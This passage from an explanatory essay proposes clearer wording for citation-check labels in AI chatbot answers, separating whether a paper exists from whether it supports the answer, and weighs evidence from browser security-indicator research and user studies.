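The researchers tried seven labels beside the padlock, including "https", "Private", "Secure" and "Safe", according to The SSL Store's *Why Chrome Tells You That HTTPS Sites are “Secure”*. Of these four, only "https" names what the browser checked, but it means nothing to people who don't know the term. The others describe what users hope for, much as "verified" does. Chrome chose "Secure", which was still attracting criticism nearly nine months later.

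### Rewriting a tick marked "Verified"

Suppose that a company wants to replace the tick in the magnesium example, where a program matched the paper's details but never compared the paper with the answer. The new label could read:

> ⓘ This paper exists, and its title, authors and year are correct.
> We have not checked whether it supports this answer.
> Closest passage: "Leg cramps were less frequent in the magnesium group." **Read the paper**

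The first line makes the paper its subject, whereas "Verified" could refer to the paper, the sentence or the whole answer. The second line names the check that didn't happen. The passage, invented for this example, lets the reader see at once that the paper is about something else. A circled "i" replaces the tick. In *New Site Security Indicators In Chrome*, Google's Emily Schechter (2016) wrote that Chrome had modelled its new icons on an international standard in which the circled "i" stands for information and the triangle for caution.

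The label would have to change with the result. If the lookup failed, it could read "We couldn't find this paper. It may not exist, or our databases may not include it." If a program also compared the answer with the paper, the second line should show which part the program read, for example "A program found support for this answer in the paper's summary, but did not read the rest." If the program found no support, the company should remove the answer or mark it with the triangle.

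The evidence for each part of the label is uneven:

| Part of the label | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The passage | Tested with AI users. Irons and colleagues' participants caught mistakes about as well with passages as with whole articles |
| The link to the paper | Tested with AI users. Sources helped Kim's participants reject wrong one-sentence answers, but most people left them closed |
| Plain words, with existence and support kept apart | Borrowed from browsers |
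| The circled "i" in place of a tick | Borrowed from browsers |
| The message when a lookup fails | Borrowed from browsers. The nearest test with AI users is Law and colleagues' error highlighting, which was never wrong |
| "We have not checked whether it supports this answer" | Untested |

Irons and colleagues' test of passages doesn't exactly match this case, because participants knew that the answer came from the article in front of them and were asked to check it. Someone reading a chatbot's answer might take the mere presence of a passage as support and not read it. The program that picks the passage also needs the full text, so labels for paywalled papers would have no passage.

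The browser evidence on wording is mixed. According to Felt and colleagues, *Browser Interfaces and Extended Validation* (2009) reported that people understood Internet Explorer 7's certificate messages better after the researchers removed the jargon and separated secrecy from identity. People similarly confuse whether a cited source exists with whether it supports the claim. But when Felt and colleagues put Chrome's warning into plain words, understanding improved only a little and behaviour hardly changed.

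Chrome's information panel is a stronger reason for caution, because its wording was exact and it still reassured most of the doubters in Google's survey. The citation message "This paper exists, and its title, authors and year are correct" is just as exact, and it could reassure people as much as "Verified" did, or more, because a list of details sounds thorough.

The panel didn't include a limit, so it isn't evidence of whether the second line of the new label would prevent this. The Green Guides' rule that seals need clear limiting words is based on regulators' judgment of how people read labels, and it doesn't establish how well those words work. In the nearest experiment with AI users, cited by Irons and colleagues, phrases expressing an AI system's own doubt lowered trust and made people more accurate. But doubt about an answer is different from a limit on a check, and readers could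 dismiss the second line as a legal disclaimer or stop noticing it after seeing it under every reference.

Few people would see a check's limit if it were behind a click, though putting it there would save space. Felt and colleagues didn't expect many users to read the extra text behind "Advanced", and Chrome users made half of their decisions about certificate warnings within 2.1 seconds. If there is room for only one line, "Not compared with this answer" would probably be more useful than saying that the cited paper exists.

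Researchers could test the wording by showing one group the old tick, a second the first line alone, and a third the first two lines, all without the passage, and counting how many unsupported answers each group accepts. Comparing the first two groups would show whether exact wording helps on its own, and comparing the last two would show whether stating the limit helps further.
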